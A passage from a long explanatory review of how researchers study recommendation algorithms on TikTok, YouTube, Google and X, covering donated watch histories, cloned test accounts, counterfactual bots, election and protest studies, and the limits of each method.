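| --- | --- | --- |
| 913 Facebook users (Keusch and colleagues) | 79% | 38% |
| 345 students (Hase and Haim) | 63% | 20% |
| 2,039 panel members (Hase and Haim) | 52% | 12% |

The number of people who say they would donate is thus a poor guide to how many will. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* repeats a figure from the abstract of a paper by Keusch and colleagues, that only about a third of the willing succeeded. The counts in Keusch and colleagues' paper, 345 of 725, give 48%. Most of those who failed and explained why mentioned technical problems.

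Donors can also leave things out. The German panel study let participants delete entries before sending their files, and about 13% of donors in its first round did so. Nobody deleted anything from a TikTok watch history, which lists only times and links. Some deleted searches, comments and the names of accounts they followed, which are readable at a glance. A donor's search history may therefore be less complete than their watch history.

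### What weighting, payment and panels can repair

Weighting makes donors from underrepresented groups count for more. To match each group's share of the survey in the addiction study, a donor in the top group would count as 0.75 of a person and a donor in the low group as 1.28. This would lower the donors' average viewing from 67 minutes a day to 64.

Weighting works if the low-group donors resemble the low-group members who did not donate. Suppose those non-donors watched for only 30 minutes a day, while the donors watched for 50. The true average would be about 56 minutes, and weighting would have removed less than a third of the error. *Digital trace data collection through data donation* (2020) recommends surveying everyone first, because researchers can adjust only for characteristics they know about. Hase and Haim point out that the assumptions behind such adjustments are often impossible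 to test.

Paying people can get more of them to take part, but the 2022 TikTok dataset suggests it doesn't necessarily make the participants more typical. Other encouragement has had little success. Hase and Haim offered some panel members a personal analysis of their media use and told some how their data could help society, but 12% donated with or without either. Among the students, those who had to accept technical help donated less often (16% to 19%) than those who got only written instructions (24%), though that experiment had fewer participants than planned.

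Researchers who recruit through a panel have background information on people who refuse to donate their data. Quotas can make a panel match the population on age, gender and education, but its members are still people who volunteer for research. Keusch and colleagues' participants had also agreed to have tracking software on their devices, and the researchers regard their results as an upper limit for the general population. A panel that selects its members at random would reduce this problem, but people could still refuse to donate.

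A panel also doesn't guarantee that donors will return. In the German study, 49 TikTok users donated in the first round, and only eight of them donated TikTok data again about six months later. In her teaching slides, *Digital Traces via Data Donations*, Hase describes the attempts to fix such problems as "limited studies, limited success".

Yang and colleagues turned away 32 people for sending the wrong kind of file, almost a third as many as they kept. A program that could read both of TikTok's formats might have saved many of those donations without paying or persuading anyone.

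## Separating the algorithm from the user: test accounts that copy a history

A watch history reflects both what a platform offered and what the user did with it. Suppose Lena, the invented student in Berlin, likes a sourdough video on Monday and has watched 30 more baking videos by Friday. TikTok may have sent them because of the like, because she finished the first few, or because it was showing baking videos to many people in Berlin that week. To find out, a researcher would need to know what TikTok would have shown her if she had swiped Monday's video away and done everything else the same.

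This is a counterfactual question, about what would have happened under different conditions. We can't answer it from Lena's export, which records only what did happen. Comparing her with someone who skipped the video helps little, since the two will differ in many other ways. Researchers can get closer by giving several test accounts the same history and then making them behave differently. If the accounts run at the same time, any difference between their feeds too large to be chance must come from the difference in behaviour.

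### Cloning TikTok accounts

Levi Kaplan and colleagues at Northeastern University used this design in *When 'For You' Isn't For You* to test whether users can get rid of a topic they no longer want. They chose cooking, which is common and mostly harmless; fitness, which can worsen people's body image; and sports betting, which TikTok restricts.

The researchers trained one account for each topic. Each account searched for its topic and watched the first 25 results, then went through 200 videos on the For You feed, watching those on the topic to the end and skipping the rest within two seconds. Cooking made up 44.5% of the cooking account's 200 videos, betting made up 44.5% of the betting account's, and fitness made up 38% of the fitness account's. In the feeds of accounts that skipped everything, 8.5% of videos were about cooking and 1.5% were about each of the other topics.

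The researchers then copied the trained accounts. They had recorded the messages the app sent to TikTok to report each view. They altered these messages to appear to come from a new account and sent them again. TikTok treated the new account as if it had played the videos, although it never had.

To check that the copying worked, Kaplan and colleagues made four clones of an account that had been watching cooking videos, and compared them with the original and with three new accounts. Scrolling through the feeds would have changed them, so the researchers used a request that returns the next 200 videos without reporting any views. All four clones had far more cooking videos in their next 200 than the new accounts did, and the researchers found no significant difference between the clones and the original.

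A check of this size can miss moderate differences. If about 30% of the videos were about cooking, the shares for two accounts could differ by nearly 12 percentage points without reaching significance at the 99% level the researchers used. The copies were also incomplete, because the technique can't reproduce searches or the videos watched from search results. But every clone of an account had the same gaps, so comparisons between clones should be fair.

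### Skipping or pressing "Not Interested"

In a preliminary test, six clones of the cooking account each went through 200 more videos, with two clones for each kind of behaviour.

| What the clones did with cooking videos | Cooking videos out of 400 | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Watched them | 122 | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 64 | 16% |
| Watched them, then pressed "Not Interested" | 19 | 4.75% |

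Skipping roughly halved the amount of cooking content compared with watching. Using the button cut it by 84%, to a level the researchers could not distinguish from accounts with no history, even though these clones watched each video first, which would normally bring more of the same. Donated histories could not have shown this, because TikTok's exports don't record use of the button. The clones differed only in what they did, so a passing burst of interest can't explain the result, though it might explain The Washington Post's finding that some topics are stickier than others.

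The main experiment had fifteen runs, five for each topic. For the first 200 videos of each run, two clones skipped videos on the topic and two pressed the button. For the next 200, one clone of each pair went back to watching the topic while its twin carried on as before. The researchers called it a relapse if the clone that went back got significantly more videos on the topic than its twin.

| | Cooking | Fitness | Sports betting |
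| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Button reduced the topic more than skipping | 3 of 5 runs | 3 of 5 runs | 4 of 5 runs |
| Relapse after skipping | 5 of 5 runs | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Relapse after using the button | 2 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

The threshold for a relapse was high. If one clone got four betting videos out of 200, its twin would have needed at least 15 for the difference to count, so a feed in which betting had tripled could still be recorded as no relapse. Five runs are also too few to establish that betting returns less readily than fitness. The fifteen runs started from only three histories, because the researchers trained one account per topic and cloned it again for each run. The results are therefore better evidence of how consistently TikTok treats copies of one account than of how its treatment varies between users.

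The experiment can't show that TikTok remembered an old interest, although "relapse" suggests it did. When a clone started watching cooking videos again, even a system with no memory would have responded by sending more. Testing for memory would require a new account that started watching cooking videos at the same time. If the clone's feed filled with cooking faster than the new account's, its history would be the likely reason. The new accounts in this experiment skipped every video, so they can't provide that comparison.

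Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your 'Not Interested' requests?* reports that unwanted topics may reappear within minutes once users stop pressing the button. That goes a little too far, since the clones had also gone back to watching videos on those topics. In the same article, co-author Piotr Sapiezynski argues that a button that doesn't work as described would violate the EU's Digital Services Act. The experiment supports a narrower complaint, that someone who has spent weeks clearing betting videos out of a feed may find it full of them again after giving in and watching some.

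Unlike real people, the accounts also had only one interest. A person who skips betting videos will usually watch something else, which helps TikTok choose what to show instead. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim that users will see effects of the same size.

### Replaying real histories on YouTube

A similar method can start from the histories of real people. Critics have long accused YouTube of leading viewers towards extreme political content, but much of the early evidence came from studies that ignored personalisation, according to *Systematic review*, a survey of research on YouTube recommendations. Later studies mostly followed either people or bots. People's histories show what they clicked on but not what YouTube offered them. Bots that click on every recommendation do record what YouTube offers, but they can't show which videos a person would have chosen.

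*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) combined the two. Its histories came from Nielsen, a market research company that recorded the desktop browsing of 87,988 Americans between October 2021 and December 2022. The researchers picked 125 stretches of 120 videos each, 32 from viewers who mostly watched centrist channels and 93 from viewers who watched far-right channels to varying degrees. Far-right histories made up about 1% of the total, so a random sample of 125 would have included one or two.

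Four bots with their own Google accounts watched the first 60 videos of a history, so that YouTube had the same information about each of them. For the next 60 videos they did different things:

- one bot went on watching what the real person had watched
- one always took the top recommendation in the sidebar, labelled "up next"
- one picked at random from the top 30 sidebar recommendations
- one picked at random from the top 15 videos on the home page.

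The researchers repeated this two or three times for most histories, because YouTube's recommendations vary even between identical accounts. They scored each video by the political leaning of its channel, with zero for the centre and positive numbers for the right. They then calculated the part of a person's viewing that they put down to preference:

preference = score of what the person watched − score of what the rule-following bot watched

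If a user's next 60 videos averaged 0.20 and the "up next" bot's averaged 0.08, the difference of 0.12 would count as the user's own preference. A negative difference would mean that YouTube's recommendations were further to the right than what the user watched.

On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real people did. The difference was small for centrist histories and grew with the number of far-right videos in the first 60. Each far-right video added about 0.003 to the difference for the "up next" bot, so 30 would add about 0.09, slightly more than one standard deviation of the scores. Home-page recommendations were the most moderate.

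A leftward lean in YouTube's recommendations could also explain this result. *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* concluded that there is such a lean, using 360 bots with histories that the researchers had put together themselves. But Hosseinmardi and colleagues ran a further experiment with far-left histories and found a similar pull towards the centre, which a leftward lean would not explain.

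They also tested how quickly YouTube adjusts when someone's interests change. Bots watched 30 videos from one of 44 far-right histories and then switched to a centrist one. After about 30 centrist videos, the sidebar looked much like that of a centrist viewer. The home page adjusted more slowly and still showed a few far-right videos after 90 centrist ones. Watching 120 far-right videos before switching slowed the home page's adjustment further, but not the sidebar's.

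### Does YouTube lead people to partisan content?

These results are strong evidence that YouTube does not push passive viewers towards extreme videos. Hosseinmardi and colleagues also conclude that what people watch mostly reflects their own preferences. That is harder to establish, because the real viewers were using YouTube's recommendations too.

Suppose a man's home page always has 15 videos, two of them far-right, and he always clicks on one of those two. A bot that picks at random will watch far-right videos 13% of the time, while he watches nothing else. The method attributes the whole difference to his preference. That is fair in that he chose the videos, but he might never have come across them without the home page. The method compares him with someone who clicks at random, so it doesn't show what he would have watched on a YouTube without recommendations. Years of earlier recommendations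 may also have shaped his tastes before he watched the first of the 60 videos.

Regression to the mean probably doesn't explain the gap. The researchers sorted the histories by the first 60 videos only, so regression would have brought the real people closer to the centre and made the gap smaller.

Other compromises are harder to assess. The bots watched each video for half as long as the person had, and compressed months of viewing into two or three days. They ran in early 2023, after the period the histories covered, and about 20% of the videos had no political score. The conclusions also apply only to YouTube after 2019, when the company changed its algorithm and said it had cut viewing of "borderline" content by at least half. Accusations made before that change may have been right.

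Slanted recommendations would not necessarily change anyone's mind. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, people watched up to five political videos, choosing each from a menu of four. Some people got menus in which most videos shared the perspective of the one they had just watched, while others got evenly split menus. The slanted menus had little effect on polarisation, though five videos are far fewer than people watch over years of use.

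### Likes, follows or watching?

Researchers still disagree about which behaviour most influences a TikTok feed. Maximilian Boeker and Aleksandra Urman, in *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok* (2022), found that following an account had the largest effect and that watching a video mattered about as much as liking it. An analysis of donated histories also seemed to show that follows and likes mattered most, although it was partly circular. When Mosnar and colleagues repeated the test-account experiments in early 2025, watching a video had the largest effect and following an account the second largest.

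They ran accounts in pairs. Both members of a pair went through the feed in the same way, except that one also liked some videos, followed some creators or watched some videos for longer. They then measured how far the feeds had moved apart, and the answer depended heavily on the measure. One measure was popularity, since feeds tend to move from big hits to more obscure videos as they become personal. These are the changes between the first and last 125 videos for accounts that picked videos or creators at random:

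| Extra behaviour | Popularity, account with the extra behaviour | Popularity, control account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Likes or follows | −67% | −18% |
| Longer watching | −2% | −38% |

By this measure, likes and follows had a large effect, and longer watching seemed to make the feed less personal. The researchers based their ranking on hashtags instead. Watching random videos for longer made the two feeds about two percentage points less similar, while liking random videos made them nine points more similar. It is hard to see why liking videos would make an account's feed more similar to the feed of an account that liked nothing.

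Much of this may be noise. Likes and follows made on TikTok's website were missing from most of the accounts' exports. If TikTok's algorithm never received them, they can't have caused the difference between −67% and −18%, and two accounts that looked the same to TikTok would have differed that much by chance. A two-point difference in hashtags would then be poor evidence that watching matters most.

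The question is therefore still open. Kaplan and colleagues used the phone app, where likes do register, but the only button they tested was "Not Interested". They avoided likes and follows so as not to affect other users. A good way to settle it would be to run cloned accounts on the app, with one clone liking videos that the other only watches.

### Why audit findings expire

Even a well-designed audit describes a platform at one moment. Mosnar and colleagues spent about nine person-months over five months repeating earlier work, mostly because so much had changed. TikTok altered its website's code several times during that period. About a quarter of the items in their accounts' feeds were advertisements and one in 20 was a live stream, far more than earlier researchers had found. Boeker and Urman's bots had simulated an interest in a sports event that was long over by the time of the repeat.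 TikTok also banned five of the new accounts towards the end of the experiment and another 15 afterwards.

The feeds of two accounts that behaved identically were about 35% similar in the 2022 study but only about 10% similar in 2025, so researchers now need more accounts or longer runs to detect the same effect.

When a new audit contradicts an old one, the algorithm, the videos in circulation or the methods may have changed. Mosnar and colleagues found that in some of the earlier tests, the bots had watched the videos they were supposed to be interested in for less time than other videos, which could explain part of the disagreement. Researchers could separate these explanations more easily if they published their code and the videos their accounts received, and repeated the same audit at regular intervals.

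Publication also takes time. Kaplan and colleagues collected the data for *When 'For You' Isn't For You* in March and April 2025, but the paper came out in May 2026, by which time a new company was running TikTok in the United States.

### Partisan skew in the 2024 US election

The largest of these experiments on TikTok was tightly controlled but did not use real people's histories. For *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues set up 21 new accounts a week for 27 weeks before the presidential election. Each ran on its own phone, with its location set to New York, Texas or Georgia. Over one day, most accounts played up to 400 videos from either Democratic or Republican channels, for a minute each. After a day's pause, they played videos from the For You feed for up to ten seconds each, regardless of the videos'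 politics.

Of 567 runs, 323 produced enough data. The others failed for reasons such as lost connections and suspended accounts. The researchers had planned to require at least 500 videos from each account but lowered this to 150 when the accounts got through fewer than expected. They then used AI models to classify videos by political stance based on their transcripts, which were available for about 23% of the unique videos.

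Accounts trained on Republican videos got about 11.5% more content favouring their own side than accounts trained on Democratic videos did. The Democratic accounts got about 7.5% more content favouring the other side than the Republican accounts did. Most of this was attacks on Democrats rather than praise for Republicans. Anti-Democratic videos made up 14.2% of what the Democratic accounts saw, while anti-Republican videos made up 5.8% of what the Republican accounts saw.

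The accounts all behaved the same way, so differences in how Democrats and Republicans use TikTok can't explain the skew. Ibrahim and colleagues also tested whether the skew arose because Republican videos were more popular. They simulated feeds that chose videos only by publicly visible counts, such as likes, comments and views, and the skew in these feeds was much smaller. Republican videos' lead in popularity would have had to be about nine times as large to explain the whole result.

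But the two groups of accounts were also trained on different kinds of channels. Although the researchers matched the channels by followers and likes, eight of the 12 Democratic ones belonged to people in office, while the Republican ones were mostly run by independent creators. TikTok may have treated the Democratic accounts as people who follow official politics and the Republican accounts as fans of political commentators. A senator's viewers may include many opponents, so an algorithm that relies on the tastes of similar users could send attacks on the senator to the Democratic accounts. The researchers acknowledge the imbalance and say they can't tell whether the skew came from TikTok's rules, the supply of videos or something else.

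The accounts were also only a week old, and all had a stated age of 22 to 24. A Democrat who has used TikTok for five years would skip many anti-Democratic videos within a second, and the feed might soon include fewer of them. In the researchers' survey of 1,008 American users, Republicans reported a greater shift towards their own side than Democrats did. That fits the experiment, but the sample wasn't representative and people's memories of a year of videos are unreliable.

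The skew may not have lasted. In January 2026, Pecher and colleagues ran four American accounts that watched and liked left-wing and right-wing videos equally. The accounts' feeds leaned clearly to the left, and slightly more so over time. Four accounts is a very small sample, and the researchers suspect that events in the United States at the time had made left-wing videos more popular. Their accounts also responded to each video, unlike those in the *Nature* study, so the results may differ because of the method as well as the date.

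### Combining realism and control

Donated histories are realistic, but researchers can't be sure what caused the patterns in them. Using test accounts, researchers can establish a cause, though only for the behaviour they chose to give those accounts.

Some researchers now use AI models to make test accounts behave more like people. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts on the social network X after the 2024 election. On each account, a language model played one of 14 invented characters and decided whether to like a post, follow its author, read the replies or move on. Some accounts with the same character listed a different age, gender or location, so the researchers could separate X's response to a profile from its response to behaviour. Real people's data doesn't allow this, because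 older and younger users, for example, also behave differently. Changing the profile had little effect on average. For individual characters, statistically significant effects appeared about twice as often as chance would predict, so perhaps half of them were due to chance.

The characters came from census and survey data rather than from anyone's history. In *PersonaAct*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models on recordings of two real people watching 1,719 short videos. Each model imitated its person for 400 videos on a Chinese video app, then reversed that person's tastes for another 400, lingering on what the person would have skipped. The feeds changed only partly. But the imitation was rough. For one of the two people, the model's predictions of viewing time were off by an average of 5.1 seconds, when half of that person's views lasted five seconds or less. The researchers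 also had no copy of either account that kept the original tastes, so some of the change may have been ordinary turnover in the feed.

If researchers replay a real user's history, they don't have to simulate anyone's behaviour until the accounts diverge. In principle, they could load a donated TikTok export into a set of clone accounts and test what the donor would have been shown after skipping a topic for a week. None of the studies described here tried this, and it would be difficult because the exports give only rough watch times and many of the videos they list can no longer be identified. Kaplan and colleagues' technique copies views from the feed but not searches, and they did not use it to copy likes or follows. The donor would also have to agree to researchers sending the history back to TikTok under another name.

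Platforms can avoid all these problems by randomly assigning real users to different versions of the algorithm. Morosini and colleagues regard such experiments as the strongest evidence available, but companies decide whether to run them and whether to publish the results. The experiments can also put people at risk. Bell (2026) writes in *Senators press TikTok on 'sinister' experiment that held back an algorithm safety feature* that a teenager who died by suicide was reportedly part of a test in which TikTok withheld safety changes from some users.

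## Elections and protests: what volunteers searched for and were shown

Before elections, researchers often want to know whether platforms show different political content to different people. This is harder to tell on a search engine than on a video feed, because the results depend on what users type as well as on anything the company knows about them. Google's exports record people's searches but not the results.

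### What a search history leaves out

According to SDR UK's *Frequently asked questions regarding Google Takeout and its use for clinical research* (2025), the search history exported from Google lists the terms a user submitted and the sites they visited on any device where they were logged in. It can go back to when they started using Google, unless they changed their activity settings. It doesn't show whether Google corrected a misspelt query.

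Suppose Lena, the invented student in Berlin, and her landlord both search for "rent cap Berlin" on the same evening. Her history shows that she then visited a tenants' association, and his shows that he visited a property owners' association. At least two explanations fit:

| | Results Lena saw | Results her landlord saw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google did not personalise | Tenants' association, owners' association, newspaper | Tenants' association, owners' association, newspaper |
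| Google personalised | Tenants' association, tenants' advice blog, newspaper | Owners' association, property magazine, newspaper |

Their exports would be the same in both cases. If they had both clicked on the newspaper, their histories would have matched even though Google had personalised two of the three results. Comparing clicks therefore doesn't show whether Google personalised the results.

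Exports are more useful for finding out what people look up. *Googling Referendum Campaigns* (Blassnig, Mitova and colleagues, 2023) used donated Google searches to study how people prepared for referendums in Switzerland, where citizens regularly vote on individual laws. Participants rarely searched for the upcoming referendums, and when they did, they mostly used neutral terms. The wording differed between groups of voters, especially on a Covid-19 law.

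If people rarely search for a referendum, personalised results have few chances to influence how they vote. But personalisation could matter most in neutral searches such as "Covid law", because the user leaves the angle largely to Google instead of choosing one, as in "Covid law dictatorship". The export can't show which results Google chose.

People who donate their searches may also not be representative of voters. *Opting in but not Donating?* examined who agreed to add their Google searches to a survey about Germany's 2025 federal election. Younger people were more likely to agree and to complete the donation. Green voters were more willing to take part, and they and voters of the liberal FDP were more likely to complete the donation, even after the researchers accounted for age, gender and education. Weighting by those three characteristics would therefore not have removed the political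 skew.

### Recording the results page

Researchers can test whether Google personalises results by having many people run the same search at the same time. AlgorithmWatch and computer scientists in Kaiserslautern did this before the German federal election of 2017. More than 4,000 volunteers installed a browser extension that searched Google at fixed times for the names of parties and leading politicians, 16 terms in all, and sent back the results.

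On average, fewer than two in ten results differed between users in searches for politicians, while up to four in ten differed in searches for parties, partly because Google showed people the websites of local party branches. The researchers treated these differences as an upper limit on personalisation, since location and chance could also have caused them. They concluded that there was little room for a filter bubble, in which an algorithm mostly shows people what they already agree with.

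Because everyone searched for the same names, differences in wording could not affect the comparison. But the test covered only a few obvious queries, for which Google may have had little reason to vary the results. A voter worried about immigration might type a question that already contains an opinion instead of searching for "Angela Merkel".

Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, recorded people's own searches instead. During the US elections of 2018 and 2020, volunteers answered a survey about their politics and installed an extension for Chrome or Firefox that saved the Google results pages they saw. The researchers compared three things:

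- exposure, the results Google displayed
- follows, the results people went on to visit
- overall engagement, the sites they visited by any route.

The final version appeared in *Nature* in 2023. It covered 102,114 searches by 275 people in 2018 and 226,035 by 418 people in 2020, according to *New research pushes back against charge that Google search engine creates partisan*, a Northeastern University article (Stening, 2023). The figures below come from the 2022 preprint, which had slightly larger samples.

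Each news site got a score from −1 to 1 based on who shared its links on Twitter. A site that only Democrats shared scored −1, and one that only Republicans shared scored 1. The researchers then calculated how far apart strong Republicans and strong Democrats were on average:

partisan gap = average score for strong Republicans − average score for strong Democrats

Suppose Democrats and Republicans see the same page with four news sites, scored −0.3, −0.2, 0 and 0.4. The gap in exposure is zero. If the Democrats click on the first site and the Republicans on the last, the gap in follows is 0.7, and it comes entirely from their choices.

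| Partisan gap | 2018 | 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Results displayed by Google | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Results people visited | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All news sites people visited | 0.206 | 0.134 |

In 2020, what Google displayed to the two groups differed only about as much as The Washington Post differs from The New York Times. All the sites they visited differed much more, roughly as much as Fox News differs from Breitbart, which is further to the right.

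Even the small gap in exposure may not have come from personalisation. In 2020, strong Republicans saw slightly more right-leaning news than independents, but the difference was no longer significant once Robertson and colleagues accounted for people's search terms. After the same adjustment, strong Republicans still chose more right-leaning results than independents did, by 0.09 points in 2018 and 0.06 in 2020. Strong Democrats' choices did not differ significantly from those of independents.

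Unreliable news followed a similar pattern. In 2020, an average of 0.72% of the results pages a participant saw included at least one unreliable news site, while such sites made up 2.03% of their follows and 1.86% of their overall engagement. The first figure counts a page even if only one of its results was unreliable, so the share of individual results would have been lower. About 12% of participants accounted for 90% of all visits to unreliable sites.

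Part of the explanation may be that people use Google to reach sites they already know. *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* attributes visits to unreliable sites largely to such searches. A search engine that shows a conspiracy site to someone who typed in its name is doing what the user asked.

The comparison between what people saw and what they chose is less exact for 2018. The researchers took that year's visits from Google's own activity history, which went back to before participants installed the extension, so some visits came from searches whose results hadn't been recorded. By 2020, Google had changed its activity history too much for the researchers to collect it the same way, so they tracked the active browser tab instead. The gap between what people saw and what they chose was larger in 2020, so the 2018 problem probably doesn't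 explain the main finding.

The study is good evidence that Google did not sort news strongly by party. It is weaker evidence about personalisation in general, because the participants searched for different things and nobody repeated their searches from another account. Google could have tailored results to someone's age or location without creating much difference between what Democrats and Republicans saw. The extension recorded only searches on computers. People also choose from the results they are shown, often from near the top of the page, so their choices partly depend on Google's ranking.

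### Political videos before elections

Before Germany's 2021 federal election, the DataSkop alliance of researchers, journalists, media educators and software developers built a desktop app to study YouTube. The app collected volunteers' recommendations as well as their histories, so it could include videos that YouTube offered but the volunteers didn't click. Browser extensions are less useful for TikTok, which most people watch on a phone. When DataSkop moved on to TikTok, it asked volunteers for exports of their data. AlgorithmWatch, one of its members, wanted to use them to study why subjects such as the climate crisis and rising food prices stayed in niches on TikTok.

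A similar partnership collected TikTok histories before the German federal election of February 2025. Two news organisations worked with the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin and the University of Zurich, and 681 people donated their histories and voting preferences. According to the Stuttgarter Zeitung, one of the news organisations, 1.2% of the videos in the average feed came from political parties and at least 1.3% from political influencers.

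Someone who watched 90 videos a day, the median for donors in the 2022 dataset, would have seen about two of these a day, or around 60 in the last four weeks of the campaign. That is a small part of a feed, but it might be more than they would otherwise see of the parties. The influencer figure is a minimum because the team looked only at a sample of the influencers with the widest reach.

The share for a typical young German could well be lower, though. The donors were mostly women, mostly between 20 and 30, and well educated, and very few lived in eastern Germany. They had answered an appeal to study an election, and the project offered each of them an analysis of their own feed, according to DIZH, a digital research programme in Zurich. People with little interest in politics had less reason to take part. The average also hides differences between feeds. An average of 1.2% for party videos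 could mean that every donor's share was 1.2%, or that one donor in ten had 12% and the rest had none.

The Weizenbaum Institute collected TikTok histories again before Berlin's state election in September 2026. A study of one city can include more people who vote on the same candidates and local issues, which makes their feeds easier to compare.

Election studies can also lose most of their TikTok data to incomplete files. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), a field experiment during the 2024 US elections, offered participants $5 for each platform's history. Participants sent 1,149 YouTube histories and 466 TikTok exports, but only 119 of the TikTok exports contained a watch history. The researchers suggest that some people had barely used their accounts, had restrictive privacy settings or ran into technical problems. Some may also have picked the wrong option in TikTok's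 download menu. If heavy users were more likely to send a complete file, the 119 histories would make political videos look more common than they were for the whole group.

### France in autumn 2026

In October 2026, the French government considered cutting off access to TikTok during a wave of protests. High-school students blockaded several hundred schools on 1 and 2 October. On 17 October, between 550,000 and 800,000 people demonstrated across the country, and some clashed with police or damaged property. Reflets.info's *Surprise : les politiques avaient tout faux à propos de la jeunesse* (2026) reports that two days later, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu called social networks the rallying point for rioters. He then asked telecoms companies to prepare to suspend TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat. CNRS's *TikTok a-t-il vraiment attisé les violences ?* (2026) reports that the government considered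 doing this on 24 October but did not go ahead.

In *Did TikTok fuel the violence of autumn 2026 in France?*, Guinaudeau, Guinaudeau and Subtil (2026) used public data to test the arguments for a ban. They analysed 964,000 videos about the protests, all posted from France between 1 September and 29 October. The videos had 16 billion views and 4.5 million comments.

The first argument was that rioters had used TikTok to organise. Before 17 October, videos giving a place or time to gather had 7.5 million views, while explicit calls for violence had about 100,000. Fewer than 0.03% of comments pointed to a private messaging group. According to *Violences sur TikTok* (2026), a summary of the study by the research centre CEPREMAP, people had not mentioned the places where violence broke out on 17 October any more often beforehand than other places.

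Another argument was that images of violence had spread the unrest. Videos showing violence got 14% of views, compared with 32% for videos about the protesters' demands and 31% for humour. A video could count in more than one category. News media posted only 1.6% of all videos but received 56% of the views of violent videos. Of the comments on those videos, 20.6% condemned the violence and 2.2% celebrated it.

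The government's supporters also argued that artificial intelligence or foreign interference had amplified the violence. Content labelled as AI-generated got less than 3% of views, and none of the researchers' six indicators pointed to a large foreign operation. Labels can miss AI videos that their makers didn't declare, so the true share could be higher.

The researchers used AI models to analyse the videos and comments, and errors matter most for the rarest categories. Explicit calls for violence made up 0.27% of comments, or about 12,000. If the model had wrongly flagged one harmless comment in a thousand, roughly 4,500 of those 12,000 would be mistakes. It could also have missed calls written as jokes or in code, and people who planned violence had good reason not to announce it publicly. The gap between 100,000 and 7.5 million views is too large for moderate errors to reverse.

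### Sixteen billion views and one person's feed

View counts are totals, and they don't show how the views were spread among people. Videos showing violence had 14% of 16 billion views, or 2.24 billion. Suppose, with an invented audience, that 20 million people accounted for all of them over the 59 days of the study. The total would be the same if everyone saw the same number of violent videos, or if half the views went to 5% of the audience:

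| | People | Violent videos each | Per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evenly spread | 20 million | 112 | About 2 |
| Concentrated: the 5% | 1 million | 1,120 | About 19 |
| Concentrated: everyone else | 19 million | 59 | 1 |

In the concentrated case, a million people would have had feeds full of violence while most others saw about one such video a day. Public data would look the same in either case. Likewise, the 100,000 views of calls for violence could have come from 100,000 people who each saw one, or from 2,000 who each saw 50. The second would be more worrying, since 2,000 people are enough to start a riot.

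View counts also don't measure how many people in France watched the videos. The videos were posted from France, but people elsewhere could watch them, and some viewers watched the same video more than once.

The researchers also compared each account's violent videos with its other videos, adjusting for the day of posting. Violent videos got 34% fewer views on accounts with fewer than 50,000 followers, but 40% more on news media accounts. This is evidence against a general boost for violence, but it doesn't show what TikTok's algorithm did, because viewers may have swiped away from shaky footage by strangers and stayed for news reports. These averages also don't rule out that the algorithm sent more and more violence to the people who kept watching it.

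### What the donated histories could add

Guinaudeau and colleagues say their results don't rule out an effect of personalised recommendations, so they asked TikTok users to donate their histories. Donors use a University of Zurich website that filters their TikTok data export on their own device. They can share the links and dates of the videos TikTok has shown them since 1 January 2026 and, optionally, their likes and favourites.

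The researchers can check each link in these histories against the 964,000 public videos they have already classified, including any since deleted. They could then work out how many violent videos each donor saw, whether a few donors saw most of them, and whether people who watched one violent video to the end were shown more afterwards. An increase would not prove that watching the first video caused it, because the number of violent videos on TikTok rose and fell with the protests.

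The later French version of the team's website, *TikTok a-t-il alimenté les violences de l'automne 2026 ?* (2026), shows that by mid-November the team was also asking for Instagram histories. These may arrive too late, because an export requested in mid-November would contain nothing from 17 October if Instagram's watch histories still go back two weeks at most. TikTok's exports go back further, but for a user who gets only three months of history, they would stop covering 17 October in mid-January 2027.

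The bigger gap is age, because only people aged 18 or over can donate, although high-school students started the movement. CEPREMAP cites Justice Ministry figures showing that minors made up 6,773 of the 7,950 people (85%) held in police custody by 13 October. Adults' feeds are a poor substitute for teenagers' feeds, because age affects what people watch and TikTok has different rules for teenagers. Researchers could include minors with a parent's consent, as the Dutch project did, but a teenager who had taken part in a riot would have little reason to hand over a record of what they had watched and when.

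As of early December 2026, the team does not appear to have published any results from the donations. The French study makes it less likely that open calls on TikTok organised the violence, but it does not show what the feeds of the people involved looked like.

### Accusations of suppression on US TikTok

In the United States, people accused TikTok of hiding political videos. Within days of the new company taking over on 23 January 2026, some users complained that their videos about immigration raids were getting no views. Others could not send private messages containing the name "Epstein". TikTok blamed technical problems after a power cut at a data centre. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, announced a review of whether the company was suppressing criticism of President Trump.

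Users could see that a video had no views or that a message had failed, but they couldn't tell why. A technical fault and deliberate suppression can look the same to the person who posted the video. To tell them apart, researchers would need to compare political videos with others posted at the same time. In a made-up example, videos about immigration raids normally get 1,000 views but drop to 200. If cooking videos from similar accounts also drop from 1,000 to 200, a general fault is more likely. If cooking videos stay at 1,000, something has affected the political videos specifically, though it could still be a faulty spam filter rather than a decision by the company.

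Viewers' exports alone are poorly suited to detecting suppression, because a video that TikTok never showed leaves no entry. Researchers would also need a list of what people had posted, like the French one. They could then check whether videos about immigration raids had become rarer in people's feeds while creators posted as many as before. Even then, the drop might have happened because viewers tired of the subject and started skipping it.

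Test accounts offer limited evidence. Pecher and colleagues' four American accounts had left-leaning feeds in January 2026, which doesn't fit a broad suppression of left-wing videos. But the new company ran TikTok for only the last nine days of that month, and TikTok could hide videos on one subject without changing an account's overall political balance.

The question has also become harder to answer. In 2024, American users' exports went back only about 180 days. If the new operator kept that limit, exports requested since about 22 July 2026 include nothing from before the takeover, so comparing feeds under the old and new owners depends on exports that people saved earlier in the year.

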